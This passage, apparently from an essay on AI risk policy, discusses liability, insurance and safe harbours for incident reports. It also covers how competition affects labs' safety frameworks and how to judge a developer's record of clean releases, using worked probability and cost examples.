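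Liability works badly for the largest losses, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Insurers also have few AI catastrophes to learn from, and one shared disaster could produce claims on all their policies at once. Nuclear power offers a partial model. American reactor operators must carry private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all of them pay into a shared fund, which gives each a reason to care about the others' safety. The law also caps what the industry owes, so the public still bears the risk of the most extreme losses.

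Liability can also discourage honesty. Hoefer points out that a candid incident report can help prevent the next failure, but is just as useful to a plaintiff trying to prove what the company knew. GovAI suggests trying out *safe harbours*, which would protect companies that report early. The protection should probably cover the act of reporting and leave the company liable for the damage. Otherwise a developer could avoid liability for a reckless test by reporting it promptly.

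### What a rival's success means for a developer's own safety margin

A rival's success is good evidence that customers want the product and that somebody can build it. It can also be evidence about how dangerous a developer's own product is, if the developer had followed the rival from the start and the two use similar models, safeguards and tests. Without those similarities, the rival's clean record is mainly evidence about the rival's own risk. A published containment method that outsiders have tried to break would be more useful to copy than a release schedule.

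Competition can still affect safety rules directly. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 framework let the company adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not increase. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the clause may not last.

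The condition about overall risk is hard to meet. Suppose a reckless rival has a 10% chance each year of causing a catastrophe that would ruin everyone, and a careful developer has a 1% chance. Their combined risk is 10.9%. If the careful developer relaxes and its risk rises to 3%, the total rises to 12.7%. Relaxing adds 1.8 percentage points, compared with 2 if the developer were alone, so the rival's recklessness hardly reduces the harm of relaxing.

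A better argument for keeping pace is that if careful developers fall too far behind, reckless ones may end up building the most powerful systems and setting the standards for everyone. That could be a good reason to accept some extra risk, but it is a strategic argument and would apply even if the rival's record were terrible. A developer that accepts this argument should write down how much risk it is adding and why, without lowering its estimate of the hazard.

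According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused training even though this hurt its competitive position, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that taking more precautions does not put a company at a disadvantage. Shared audits would also help, because a developer could then respond to what its rivals actually do.

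### When discounting goes too far

A critic who attributes every success to luck has stopped learning from evidence. Critics should say in advance what would count against their view. Someone who believes each release has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe should see a 72% chance of at least one in twelve releases. If the critic named the developer beforehand and none occurs, that is evidence against the critic's view, and they should admit it. In the illustrative example, about 40 clean releases by a developer chosen in advance reduce the probability of the 10% hypothesis to below 1%. The critic can still argue that the newest models are more dangerous than the earlier ones, but should say before the next release which changes would restart the count.

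The records of cautious developers need the same discount. On its record alone, a cautious developer with four clean releases has a mean hazard of 2.9%, higher than the 1.8% of the bold rival with twelve, because it has been tested less often. Its caution may well make it safer, but the evidence for that has to come from its safeguards, near misses and outside reviews. The bold rival should be allowed to offer the same kinds of evidence.

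Discounting a record too heavily can also lose money. Suppose each release brings society $1 billion in benefits and a catastrophe costs $50 billion, so a release is worthwhile if the hazard is below 2%. An observer who chose the developer in advance but ignores its twelve clean releases will estimate the hazard at 3.7% and block a release worth about $120 million on average. An observer who found the developer on a list of survivors and wrongly uses 1.8% will approve a release that loses $850 million on average. Which mistake is worse depends on the size of the benefit. If it were $1.8 billion, the first mistake would cost about $920 million and the second only about $50 million.

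According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei wants to slow AI development but rejects stopping it, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first. His company profits from continued development, which is a reason to check his estimates, but forgone benefits are real losses even though nobody can identify the people who would have received them. A developer may also be fast because its engineers are skilled at finding faults quickly, and an observer who attributes all its success to luck will fail to learn from that skill.

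A long clean record alone is unlikely to settle the matter. The observer in the example would need about 325 clean releases, or 27 years at one a month, to become 95% sure that the hazard is 0.1%. An aggressive developer could make a convincing case much sooner. Observers would need to have picked it out before the outcome was known, and its record would need to include several releases at the present level of danger. It would publish its near misses and its number of runs, and let outsiders search its logs for near misses it had overlooked. Its near misses would have left several safeguards intact, its registered forecasts would have proved accurate, and its reviewers would have blocked some releases. It would also have enough insurance or capital to pay for much of the damage it might do. If an aggressive developer met all these conditions and its cautious competitor had only a reputation,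 the aggressive one would have the better claim to be safe.
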